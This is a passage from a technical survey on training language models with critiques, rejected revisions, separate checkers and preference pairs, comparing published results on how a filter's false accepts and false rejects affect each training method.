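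### Several revisions for each critique

The usual remedy is to draw several revisions from each critique and score the critique by the share that the filter accepts. If the filter accepts 7 of 8 revisions from the chosen critique above and 2 of 8 from the rejected one, the critiques score 0.875 and 0.25. One bad revision or one wrong verdict then changes a score by only 0.125 at most.

In the calculation above, ranking critiques by eight revisions each and dropping ties lowers the share of wrong records from 27% to 12%. Keeping only pairs whose counts differ by at least five, such as 7 and 2, lowers it to under 1%. But only about 9% of pairs differ by that much, and each pair requires sixteen revisions and sixteen verdicts.

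Small differences between critiques are much harder to detect. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* when they tried to identify which step had caused a mathematical solution to fail. A typical step lowered the chance of reaching the right answer by about five percentage points. They calculated that reliably detecting a change of that size would take roughly 1,600 sampled continuations before the step and as many after it.

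Averaging works when the filter's errors are random. Let *q* be the share of a critique's revisions that are good, and let *a* and *b* again be the shares of good and bad revisions that the filter accepts. Then

expected acceptance rate = b + (a − b)q = b + Jq.

When J is 0.6, a real difference of 40 points between two critiques shrinks to 24. For example, 80% and 40% become 68% and 44%. Any filter with a J above zero keeps the critiques in the same order, provided its error rates are the same for both critiques' revisions.

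A consistent bias in the judge breaks that condition. Suppose a judge that mistakes evasion for tact accepts 30% of plans and 90% of evasive replies. One critique leads to seven plans and one evasive reply, and the other leads to two plans and six evasive replies. The expected acceptance rate is 37.5% for the better critique and 75% for the worse one, so drawing more revisions makes the wrong ranking more certain.

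### Critics rewarded for better revisions

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, applied this remedy to dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code. A critic wrote four critiques of each of 8,000 original responses, and the writer produced five revisions from each critique. A 72-billion-parameter judge compared every revision with its original twice, swapping their order the second time. Each critique's score was the average of its ten comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win.

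Their loss gives each critique a fixed target probability equal to its starting probability times exp(score/β), divided by the average of exp(score/β) over the critiques of that original. If the only two critiques score 0.875 and 0.25 and β is 0.5, the better one should become 1.55 times as likely and the worse one 0.45 times as likely. Training stops pushing a poor critique down once its probability reaches the target, which avoids the runaway suppression that negative weights can cause.

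The table shows results for a critic based on Llama 3 8B. The first column is GPT-4's average preference for the revision over the original, with ties counting as half. The other columns give the accuracy of revised math answers. The comparison critic was trained with DPO on pairs of critiques that the judge had compared without considering any revisions.

| Critic | Preference for revision | MATH | GSM8K |
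|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | – | 17.1% | 42.1% |
| Untrained | 75.8% | 25.4% | 58.1% |
| Trained on preferred critiques | 72.9% | 21.9% | 60.8% |
| Trained on revision success | 84.3% | 32.3% | 71.0% |

A critique that reads well doesn't always help the writer. When people compared the two trained critics on 200 answers, they preferred critiques from the critic trained on revision success by 38% to 29.5%. They preferred the revisions based on its critiques by a wider margin, 47.5% to 27%.

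Cutting the data to two critiques per original and one revision per critique made results only slightly worse. Training averages over thousands of records, so it can smooth out random errors in individual scores. Yu and colleagues also tried other judges. The least accurate one produced the worst critic, but the rest, including the critic itself, gave similar results. GPT-4 graded that comparison, so any bias it shared with the other judges wouldn't show up.

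In programming, unit tests can replace the judge. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a critic a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise. The critic wrote several critiques of the same program, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The researchers used this comparison because training a second network to predict each critique's value proved unstable. The reward was noisy because one critique can lead to many different programs.

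On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the writer model solved 7.88% at the first attempt and 8.36% after a critique from an untrained critic. The trained critic raised this to 11.76% after one revision and 15.15% after three. An untrained critic also reached 11.76% after one revision, but only when it was given the test results.

A reward based only on the revision doesn't teach a critic to recognise when an original is already right. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested several such rewards on GSM8K in *Critique-RL*. Critics rewarded for correct final answers became too cautious and encouraged the writer to leave its answers alone. A critic rewarded mainly for repairing wrong answers pushed for changes that also spoiled right ones. Each critic got better at judging one kind of original, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

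Xi and colleagues therefore first trained the critic to classify original responses as right or wrong. They then rewarded it for successful revisions, while keeping a smaller reward for correct verdicts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH was 45.7% without a critic, 53.9% with Xie and colleagues' method, and 58.4% with the new critic. The new critic's verdicts were right 85.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% for Xie and colleagues' method. Written principles don't come with an answer key for original responses, so a filter would have to supply both rewards, and its errors would enter the critic's training through each of them.

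Kim and colleagues addressed attribution more directly. Their judge reads the prompt, original, critique and revision together. It assesses whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the revision follows the critique, whether the criticized aspect improves and whether both texts stay faithful to the prompt, then gives an overall score from 1 to 10. An improvement unrelated to the critique adds little to the score. A sound critique scores low if the writer fails to carry it out, because the aim is to train a critic whose advice this particular writer can use.

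The table gives scores on WritingBench. In the first column, the writer revises its answers with the critic's help. In the second, the writer answers alone after DPO training on pairs that rank revisions above their originals.

| Critic | Revised answers | Writer after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.33 | 72.33 |
| Untrained, 120 billion parameters | 73.82 | 75.41 |
| Rewarded for critique quality | 74.23 | 75.18 |
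| Rewarded for the revision's improvement | 74.44 | 75.63 |
| Rewarded for the whole sequence | 75.11 | 75.96 |

Judging the whole sequence worked best, but after DPO it scored only 0.33 points higher than rewarding only the revision's improvement. Better attribution therefore helps, although the simpler reward gives most of the benefit. The match between critic and writer mattered more. With a critic trained using a smaller writer from another model family, the final score reached only 74.62, so contrastive critique data from one writer may be less useful for another.

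The judge's separate assessments could also help a developer find the cause of a rejection. If the critique is sound and the revision ignores it, the writer probably failed. If the revision follows a sound critique and improves the answer but the filter still rejects it, the filter may be wrong. This works only if the judge doesn't share the filter's bias. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 sequences, it agreed with the original judge on 77.9% of untied rankings, but two judges can agree because they make the same mistake.

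A more cautious option is not to penalise a critique for a failed repair. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic for detecting sarcasm in posts with images, treats feedback as neutral if it brings no observable improvement. This avoids penalising good critiques when a weak writer fails to use them, but it discards some of the evidence in rejected revisions.

### Fine-tuning on critiques of flawed answers

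Training a model to write critiques can also make it better at answering questions. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) gave models a question and an answer that might be wrong, and trained them to reproduce GPT-4o's critique of the answer. The answer is only part of the input, so the loss doesn't directly raise or lower its probability. At test time, the models answered new questions without critiquing or revising their answers.

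Each training set had 50,000 examples. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests. The row for answers that GPT-4o accepted shows the results of hard filtering.

| Training text | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Unfiltered answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Answers GPT-4o accepted | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
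| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

Training on critiques beat the best alternative by 3.5 to 10.4 points. Part of its lead over hard filtering comes from GPT-4o's knowledge, which the critiques contain and the accepted answers mostly don't. That knowledge can't explain its lead over training on GPT-4o's own answers. But about 56% of the criticised answers were right, and the experiment doesn't show how much the wrong ones contributed to the gains.

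The method worked despite some bad critiques. The researchers inspected 50 critiques and found inaccuracies in about 20%, including missed errors and correct steps marked as wrong. Using critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini lowered the average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 57.1% to 52.0%, still well above hard filtering. However, Wang, Yue and Chen found that having models criticise and refine their own answers at test time gave worse results than answering directly.

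In *Double-Checker* (2025), the training record for a wrong first answer contains the question, that answer, a critique, new reasoning and a corrected answer. If the first answer is right, the record uses template text in place of the new reasoning and corrected answer. A developer could use a rejected revision as the wrong answer, but would also need a good revision to use as the corrected one.

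### Text with a label that marks it as bad

A developer can also train the writer on rejected revisions with a label such as "rejected" and on accepted ones with "accepted", then ask for accepted text when the model is in use. The loss still raises the probability of each rejected revision, but only when the label is present:

L = −log p(rejected revision | prompt, "rejected").

However, the model uses the same parameters with and without the label, so it may also become more likely to write the rejected revision when the label is absent.

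In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a related method much earlier in training. They inserted a special tag into harmful web text, so the model learned to predict the tag when a passage was becoming harmful. A search procedure then steered generation away from continuations likely to produce the tag. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the same tagging method, in which the tag has a 5% chance of appearing at each token position in a harmful text. Unlike a single label at the start, this lets the model detect harm partway through an answer.

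Maini and colleagues reduced the success rate of attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8% to 8.4%. Their safety measures also included filtering, rewriting harmful text and training on refusals, so the tag accounts for only part of the reduction. They also report that if the model is taught the tag only during fine-tuning, the effect fails after further training on harmless data. This is a serious limitation because developers would normally add labelled revisions during fine-tuning.

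Experiments with false facts show more clearly the risk that a model learns the text itself. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on invented documents labeled as synthetic and false. The models believed the false claims less than they would have without the labels, but training could still increase their belief. When the researchers instead trained the models with an instruction to pretend that the false facts were true, then removed the instruction before testing, the models no longer believed them.

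For rejected revisions, this suggests using an explicit instruction, such as "write a reply that the reviewer would reject", instead of a warning label. This is an extrapolation, because a habit of evasion may not behave like a belief about the world. Labels also don't correct the filter's mistakes. If the filter rejects good plans, the model learns to associate plans with the bad label, and asking for accepted text may then steer the model away from plans.

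### V-STaR's separate checker

Hard filtering and checker training can use the same batch of answers. In *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), the writer trained only on correct solutions, while a separate checker trained on both correct and incorrect ones. The writer sampled 16 solutions per problem in each of three rounds. The researchers trained the checker with DPO on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. At test time, the writer produced many candidates, and the system chose the one the checker gave the highest probability.

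With Llama 2 models, V-STaR improved on earlier self-training and checking methods by 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming. Some comparisons are uneven, because V-STaR chose from 64 candidates while the self-training methods had one attempt. But V-STaR beat a majority vote and a checker trained in a single round with the same total number of samples. Llama 2 is now old, but separating the writer from the checker is still a useful way to keep negative examples out of the writer's training.

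Hosseini and colleagues also had the checker write solutions. It began to get worse at solving problems after a small number of DPO updates, while it got much better at choosing among 64 candidates within 2,000 updates. Likelihood displacement could explain this pattern, though they didn't test for it. It makes right solutions less probable, so the model writes them less often, but the model can still choose well as long as it ranks right solutions above wrong ones.

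Xiong and colleagues achieved a similar separation within one model. They froze the writer and trained a small set of additional weights that turned it into a checker of reasoning steps. These weights were active only during scoring, so they couldn't change the writer's probabilities. They labelled steps by how often continuations reached the right answer, and left uncertain steps out of training. When the checker rejected a step, the writer tried again from the same point. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose by 5.4 to 10.1 points across three models, and the models generated 21% to 40% more text.

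### When the checker chooses the answer

The filter's errors stay confined to a separate checker only until something uses its scores. Suppose a writer produces a good plan 80% of the time and an evasive reply 20% of the time, and the checker has learned to score every evasive reply above every plan. Without the checker, 20% of users receive an evasive reply. If the checker chooses from eight candidates, 83% of users do, because that is the chance that at least one candidate is evasive. With 64 candidates, almost everyone receives an evasive reply, even though the writer hasn't changed.

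Real checkers are seldom this bad, but they can still lose most of the benefit of extra samples. Xiong and colleagues had an outside checker score reasoning steps and choose from eight complete solutions. Average accuracy changed by +0.1, −0.9 and +1.4 points for the three models, while a simple majority vote over eight solutions gained 7.9, 5.1 and 13.9 points. The checker often failed to choose good solutions that were available. V-STaR's lead over majority voting also began to shrink slightly with more than 64 candidates, perhaps because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the checker overrates. Majority voting can't be used for open-ended revisions, because they have no final answer to count.

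If the chosen answers then become training data, the checker's errors also affect the writer. A biased critic can affect the writer too if the writer trains on revisions the critic guided, as in Kim and colleagues' work. Even an accurate checker may add little when used to select training data. Hosseini and colleagues used theirs to choose which correct programs the writer should learn from and found no substantial gain.

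Postponing the errors is still useful, because a developer can compare the checker's choices with people's before relying on it, and can replace a faulty checker without retraining the writer. The developer can also limit the checker's influence. The method of Xiong and colleagues caps both the attempts at each step and the total rejections, so a faulty checker can't keep rejecting good text until the writer produces something that passes.

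## What negatives add when the labels are right

The argument for training on rejected revisions is that accepted examples leave some of a model's bad habits in place, rejected examples reveal them, and training can then weaken them without damaging what good and bad answers share. Mathematics is the best place to test these premises because an answer key keeps the filter's errors small. Most of the evidence therefore comes from ordinary sampled solutions, not revisions. The key also checks only the final answer.

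### What accepted answers leave in place

A solution can reach the right answer despite a useless step. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 4 apples and 3 pears cost $25, and 7 apples and 6 pears cost $49. Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives the price of an apple, $1. Adding the two equations shows that 11 apples and 9 pears cost $74, which is true but doesn't help. If a model adds the equations first and then finds the right method, hard filtering accepts the whole solution, and fine-tuning makes the useless addition more likely.

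Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B on growing numbers of correct solutions that an earlier version of the model had written to the same 8,000 or 16,000 problems. Accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually fell as they added more solutions. To check whether bad steps were to blame, they took correct solutions and inserted steps after which the model usually went wrong. Every solution still ended in the right answer, but a model trained on them did worse than the one that had written the solutions.

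Hard filtering comes close to methods that use wrong answers when the model keeps writing new solutions during training. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) sampled four solutions to each problem, trained only on the right ones, and repeated this with the updated model. They also corrected for how much the model had changed since it wrote the solutions. GRPO, which also makes wrong solutions less likely, scored less than a point higher. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.1% on three mathematics tests with filtering and 56.3% with GRPO, and a smaller Llama model averaged 27.6% and 28.4%.

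Training on right solutions alone was faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 rounds, but it slowed as the model's solutions became less varied, and GRPO overtook it. When the researchers loosened a limit on how fast training could raise probabilities, the Llama model kept more of its variety and did better in the later rounds, while still training only on right solutions. Negatives may therefore help partly by preserving variety, which a developer can also do in other ways.

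### Finding the step that went wrong

The second premise needs some care, because most steps in a wrong solution may be right. Setlur and colleagues located the mistake by sampling. They took a wrong solution, cut it off after a given step, and had the model finish it several times. The share of attempts that reached the right answer gave the value of that step. A step's *advantage* is the change in value that it causes:

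advantage of step i = value after step i − value after step i − 1.

If 60% of attempts succeed before the model adds the two fruit equations and 35% succeed afterwards, the addition has an advantage of −25 percentage points, even though it contains no error.

In most of their experiments, the researchers defined a step's value as the chance that at least one of five attempts from it succeeds. If 10% of single attempts from a step succeed, its value is 41%. They ended the rejected text at the first step after which the model could no longer be expected to recover. For DPO, they paired this shortened text with a correct solution to the same problem. They used eight wrong solutions per problem.

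These pairs gave the same accuracy as fine-tuning on eight times as many problems with solutions from stronger models. Hard filtering of the model's own solutions was already equivalent to doubling the data, so the negatives account for about a fourfold gain. Even the full eightfold gain improves accuracy only modestly, because errors fell slowly as the data grew. They were roughly proportional to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of examples. At those rates, eight times the data reduces errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

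Ordinary DPO on whole right and wrong solutions did no better than fine-tuning, even after the researchers adjusted β, but the step-level pairs raised the accuracy of the model they had made worse with bad steps by more than 6%. Another version of the method, which only imitated high-advantage steps from both right and wrong solutions, also prevented the levelling off. Some of the gain may therefore come from identifying good steps, without making any text less likely.

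The step labels also depend on the model that finishes the solutions. On a small path-finding puzzle, negatives stopped helping once the model had memorised its training answers. It could then reach the right answer from memory even after a bad step, so the bad step received a high value.

Rejected answers can be useful even if another model wrote them. In *Harnessing Negative Signals*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on solutions by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Their method, Reinforcement Distillation (REDI), first fine-tuned the model on 78,000 correct solutions, then trained it on 53,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. Fine-tuning levelled off after about five passes through the data, at an average of 45.8% on five tests. The second stage raised the average to 49.5%, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 80.4% to 83.1%.

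In this experiment, the "correct" labels were cleaner than the "incorrect" ones. Xu and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if a language-model judge and a rule-based checker both accepted it, and counted all others as incorrect, including those on which the two disagreed. The gain is therefore evidence that negatives can help even when some of them are false rejects, although the paper doesn't say how many there were.

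### Where the removed probability goes

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out which answers gain probability when training penalises a wrong one. Suppose the model has written a word in a wrong solution, and had given that word a probability of p. Each other word v had a probability of p_v. A penalty changes the words' scores, from which the model calculates their probabilities, in these proportions:

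- the written word: −p(1 − p);
- each other word v: +p × p_v.

When training penalises a word, the alternatives that were already likely gain the most. Suppose that, after writing down the two fruit equations, the model starts its next sentence with "Add" 50% of the time, "Double" 30%, "Solve" 15% and one other word 5%. "Double" and "Solve" each lead to a valid method. If a solution starting with "Add" fails, one step of size 1 on the scores lowers "Add" to 41% and raises both valid options, "Double" to 37% and "Solve" to 17%. Rewarding a correct solution that starts with "Double" would also raise that word to 37%, but it would take some probability from the other valid method, lowering "Solve" slightly to 14%.

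Zhu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only the right or only the wrong solutions from its own fresh samples. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded and how often at least one of 256 attempts did. In the last row, right solutions had a tenth of the weight of wrong ones.

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
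| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, mostly wrong | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training on wrong solutions alone worked nearly as well as GRPO when the model had one try per problem, and it didn't lower the score when the model had 256 tries. Since the MATH score for 256 tries stayed at 96.9%, the model probably became more likely to use methods it already knew, rather than learning to solve new kinds of problem. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the differences in the last column amount to a few problems each.

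The method depends on the model's next choice being good. Zhu and colleagues mostly used Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics for their size. Accuracy also fell when they trained on wrong solutions alone for hundreds of steps. Adding the right solutions at a tenth of the weight prevented the drop.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues appear to have found the opposite, concluding that incorrect samples are particularly harmful. They trained the small Llama model with a reward of +1 for right solutions and −1 for wrong ones. The most helpful change, which they call "remove all wrong", dropped only the problems on which all four sampled solutions were wrong. Wrong solutions stayed in the training data whenever another solution to the same problem was right. If the model got each problem right 30% of the time, the change would drop about a third of the wrong solutions (0.7³ = 34%).

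This result fits the formula. If four attempts out of four fail, the model's next most likely attempts are probably wrong too, so the penalty mostly moves probability from one wrong answer to another. GRPO avoids this by subtracting the group's average reward, which gives zero when all four rewards are equal. Zhu and colleagues' model had fewer problems on which every attempt failed. Before training, it found a right answer within eight tries for 88.4% of the MATH test problems.

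### Fresh samples and stored ones

Stored wrong answers return on every pass through the data, so training on them needs some guard against runaway suppression. RIFT's linear penalty is one. REDI instead gives the wrong solution a smaller weight, α:

L = −log π(y_w | x)/|y_w| + α log π(y_l | x)/|y_l|.

Here y_w is the right solution, y_l is the wrong one, and dividing by the number of tokens stops long solutions from dominating. With α = 0, this is ordinary fine-tuning on right solutions. With α = 1 and a high learning rate, the model soon became less likely to write either solution, and its accuracy collapsed. With α = 0.8 and the same learning rate, it learned just as fast and didn't collapse.

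Smaller weights of 0.5 and 0.2 gave lower peak accuracy, which suggests that the wrong solutions did contribute. In RIFT, by contrast, changing the penalty made almost no difference. But the loss still has no lower limit, and Xu and colleagues made only one pass through the pairs, so a weight of 0.8 might not be safe in longer training.

REDI also did slightly better than DPO on the same stored pairs. Both started from a model that had been trained for three passes on the correct solutions and averaged 41.9%. DPO raised the average to 47.2% and REDI to 48.3%. A model trained for five passes on the correct solutions reached 45.8%, so more training on correct solutions could account for most of the gain over the starting point. The choice of loss mattered less than having good data.

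### What a pair adds to a penalty

When training only penalizes a rejected answer, what replaces it depends on the model's existing tendencies. A preference pair also indicates how the answer should change. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that the difference between two answers can improve a model even if both are worse than what it normally writes.

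The first demonstration used bold section headings, which are easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. It had learned from these pairs to use more headings, but nothing in them showed how many would be too many. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

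The same approach worked for general quality. The researchers took a public preference dataset and removed all answers by models about as good as Llama 3 or better. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the better answer in each remaining pair lowered its average on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

Geng and colleagues explain this with a simple classifier whose accuracy depends only on its angle to an ideal direction. Let the ideal be (1, 0) and the model be (0.8, 0.6), where the second number represents error. Let a weak teacher be (0.30, 0.95) and a weaker one (0.10, 0.99). Moving the model towards the weak teacher adds mostly error. Subtracting the weaker teacher from the weak one cancels the error they share and leaves (0.20, −0.04), which points close to the ideal direction. Adding this difference to the model gives (1.0, 0.56), which is at a smaller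 angle to the ideal.

If the two teachers made opposite errors, the errors would add up instead of cancelling. Geng and colleagues prove that most pairs of teachers still work when there are many dimensions, because the teachers' errors rarely line up with the model's own. CLAIR's minimal revisions reduce the same risk by keeping irrelevant differences between the two texts small.

In a larger test, an open 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, was trained to prefer answers by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answers by a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average on 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu data, which used much stronger models and GPT-4o as a judge, gave 63.0. GPT-4o agreed with the rule "the bigger model is better" on 80.5% of the pairs, so exact labels weren't essential. But Tülu got worse when both answers came from far stronger models, with a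 72-billion-parameter model's answers preferred to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one. The probabilities of both answers fell during training, so likelihood displacement may have suppressed good text.

Whether the rejected answer is clearly worse than the chosen one seems to matter much more than how bad it is. Geng and colleagues found that a larger quality gap helped only up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found something similar with the same starting model. They had a reward model rank five answers to each prompt and built DPO pairs from different ranks. The scores below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length. The starting model scored 12.7% before DPO.

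| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Second best | 33.6% |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9% |
| Fourth best | Worst | 25.8% |

Making the rejected answer much better lowered scores by about 3 points, while making the chosen answer much worse lowered them by about 11. In a stricter test, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen answers the same and widened the quality gap by using worse rejected ones, which added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

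The two papers disagree about how much the chosen answer matters. Geng and colleagues found that improving the chosen answer made little difference once it was as good as the model's own. Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. In Pan and colleagues' stricter comparison, better chosen answers added 7 points or more on AlpacaEval 2, which is scored by a judge, but only 0.7 to 2.8 points on GSM8K, which has an answer key. Neither paper shows that the rejected answer is unnecessary. Pan and colleagues compared better and worse rejected answers, and in Geng and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone often did harm.

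Pan and colleagues also tested DPO with fixed, high-quality chosen answers and rejected answers freshly sampled from the model. It scored 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for fine-tuning on the chosen answers. The scores are similar because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a model's own samples. Raising every answer in proportion to how often it appears leaves the probabilities unchanged, so penalising random samples has almost no average effect. Negative examples are informative only if they were selected for being bad, as in the work of Zhu and colleagues, who penalised fresh samples that a checker had marked wrong.

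### Whether negatives preserve variety

A model that always gives the same answer gains nothing from a second attempt, so success over many attempts is a rough measure of variety. Zhu and colleagues found that, by this measure, negatives preserved variety and positives reduced it. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) had more mixed results in *Learning from Saturated Data*, but they used a different kind of negative. They kept only problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter model had solved in all eight attempts, so both answers in each of their main DPO pairs were right.

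They ranked the correct answers by the model's own judgments, those of a 30-billion-parameter model, or the model's average certainty about each next token, and used the lowest-ranked correct answer as the rejected one. The table compares their results, in percentage points, with those of the other experiments. "Sums" are long additions and subtractions, and the last column gives the number of tries in brackets.

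| Experiment | Rejected answers | Compared with | One try | Many tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, right only, MATH | None | Untrained model | +10.9 | −5.7 (256) |
| Zhu and colleagues, wrong only, MATH | Wrong, fresh | Untrained model | +12.5 | 0.0 (256) |
| Xu and colleagues, five tests | Wrong, stored | Fine-tuned model | +3.7 | +3.1 (16) |
| Hiss and colleagues, sums, ranked by certainty | Right, stored | Fine-tuning | −3.1 | +3.3 (8) |
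| Hiss and colleagues, sums, own judgments | Right, stored | Fine-tuning | −5.4 | −2.8 (8) |
| Hiss and colleagues, GSM8K, larger judge | Right, stored | Fine-tuning | +7.4 | +1.2 (8) |

The results are compatible. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that stored negatives can preserve variety, although in one of their runs the score for 16 tries on one test fell from 86.7% to 81.9%. The clearest loss of variety came from training on right answers alone. When the rejected answers are also right, the outcome depends on the ranking, because training favours some right answers over others. The test of sums had only 200 problems, so a gap of 3 points is about six problems.

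Pan and colleagues' theory shows how ranking right answers could reduce variety. If the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws, the model that minimises the DPO loss gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × [π_w(y | x)/π_l(y | x)]^(1/β),

where π_w and π_l are the answer's frequencies among the chosen and rejected texts. Suppose two equally good methods start out equally common, but the judge slightly prefers the first, which makes up 60% of the chosen answers and 40% of the rejected ones. With β = 0.1, the ideal solution favours the first method by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. Real training stops well before that, but even a weak stylistic preference pushes the model towards a single method. If the rejected answers are all wrong, a method loses ground only if it produces more mistakes.

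The rankings also have to reflect the quality of the answers. On GSM8K, training on random rankings left the accuracy of Hiss and colleagues' model almost unchanged, at 67.7% compared with 67.8% before. Training on the larger judge's rankings raised it to 75.5%. The model's own judgments had a slight negative correlation with the larger judge's (−0.2). DPO on the model's own judgments still raised accuracy to 69.3%, but a method that trained on the full ranking of all eight answers lowered it to 55.4%.

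### Revisions without an answer key

The first premise seems plausible for revisions judged against principles. A judge that gives one verdict on a whole revision may accept a good quitting plan that still contains a moralising sentence, just as a solution with a useless step can still match the answer key. But Setlur and colleagues' way of finding the bad step doesn't transfer directly, because a moralising sentence may not spoil the advice that follows it. A developer could instead delete one sentence at a time and ask the judge to compare each shortened version with the original, but none of these experiments included that test.

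The second premise is weaker for revisions than for sampled solutions. The model wrote the rejected revision after reading a critique, so the text may not reflect how it answers the prompt alone. For example, if the model would almost never send a smoker the evasive reply unless told to stop moralising, training against that reply targets behaviour the model doesn't normally show. DPO would still lower the reply's probability. A developer can check for this before training by comparing the log-probabilities, given the prompt alone, of the rejected revision and the model's ordinary answers of similar length.

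Even on an open-ended prompt with many good answers, the removed probability goes mostly to the answers the model already gives most often. Suppose the model answers the smoker with a lecture 60% of the time, an evasive reply 25% of the time and a plan 15% of the time. If we apply Zhu and colleagues' formula to whole answers as if they were single words, one step against the evasive reply lowers it to about 20%, raises the lecture to 66% and slightly lowers the plan, to 14.7%. For a prompt like this, pairing the evasive reply with an accepted revision is safer than only penalizing it, because the pair also makes the plan more likely.

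If every revision failed, only the original can be paired with the rejected revisions. Geng and colleagues ran a similar experiment with general prompts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a weaker model, and its average on eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning the model on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. Ranking originals above clearly worse revisions might therefore help a little, even though the originals are nothing new to the model.

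Zhu and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for subjective tasks. In mathematics, a wrong answer is wrong regardless of the other samples. But a reward model's scores are usually centred on the batch average, so whether a revision counts as a positive or negative example can depend on how good the other revisions in the batch are.

Training a model to moralise less also has no natural stopping point, whereas a mathematical solution can't become more correct once it is right. Pairs that consistently prefer the less moralising text could push the model too far, as happened with the heading pairs, so that it gives no advice at all instead of giving it tactfully. A developer would need some pairs in which the rejected revision went too far.

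## How a filter's mistakes enter each kind of training

A filter that checks revisions against written principles has no answer key, so it will accept some bad revisions and reject some good ones. The effect of each mistake depends on how the developer uses its decisions.

| Use of the verdict | After a false accept | After a false reject |
|---|---|---|
| Hard filtering | The model imitates a bad revision | The model loses one good example |
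| Reward weights | The model imitates a bad revision | The model imitates a good revision too weakly |
| Penalties, including KTO | The model imitates a bad revision | The model moves away from a good revision |
| Pairs with the original | The model learns to prefer a bad revision to a better original | The model learns to prefer an original to a better revision |
| Separate checker | The checker scores similar texts too high | The checker scores similar texts too low |

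A false accept does about the same harm under every method that trains the writer. The methods differ mainly in the effect of a false reject. If a method penalizes rejected plans, the penalty on a good plan counteracts what the writer learns from the good plans that the filter accepted for other prompts.

### The net push on good and bad revisions

A simplified calculation, which doesn't come from any of the studies, shows when the acceptances outweigh this damage. Count each accepted revision as a push of +1 towards texts like it, and each rejected revision as a push of −λ, where λ is the weight the developer puts on negatives. As before, *g* is the share of revisions that are good, and *a* and *b* are the shares of good and bad revisions that the filter accepts. Then

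net push on good text = g[a − λ(1 − a)],

net push on bad text = (1 − g)[b − λ(1 − b)].

Hard filtering is the case λ = 0. In the running example, it gives a push of +0.48 towards good text and +0.08 towards bad text, so the model still learns a little from bad revisions. At λ = 1, the rejected good revisions reduce the push towards good text to +0.36, and the push towards bad text falls to −0.24. The table repeats the calculation for the five filters compared earlier, again with 60% of revisions good.

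| Filter | Good, λ = 0 | Bad, λ = 0 | Good, λ = 1 | Bad, λ = 1 | Useful range of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | +0.48 | +0.08 | +0.36 | −0.24 | 0.25 to 4 |
| Stricter | +0.30 | +0.02 | 0 | −0.36 | 0.05 to 1 |
| More lenient | +0.57 | +0.20 | +0.54 | 0 | 1 to 19 |
| Language-model checker | +0.50 | +0.13 | +0.41 | −0.13 | 0.51 to 5.2 |
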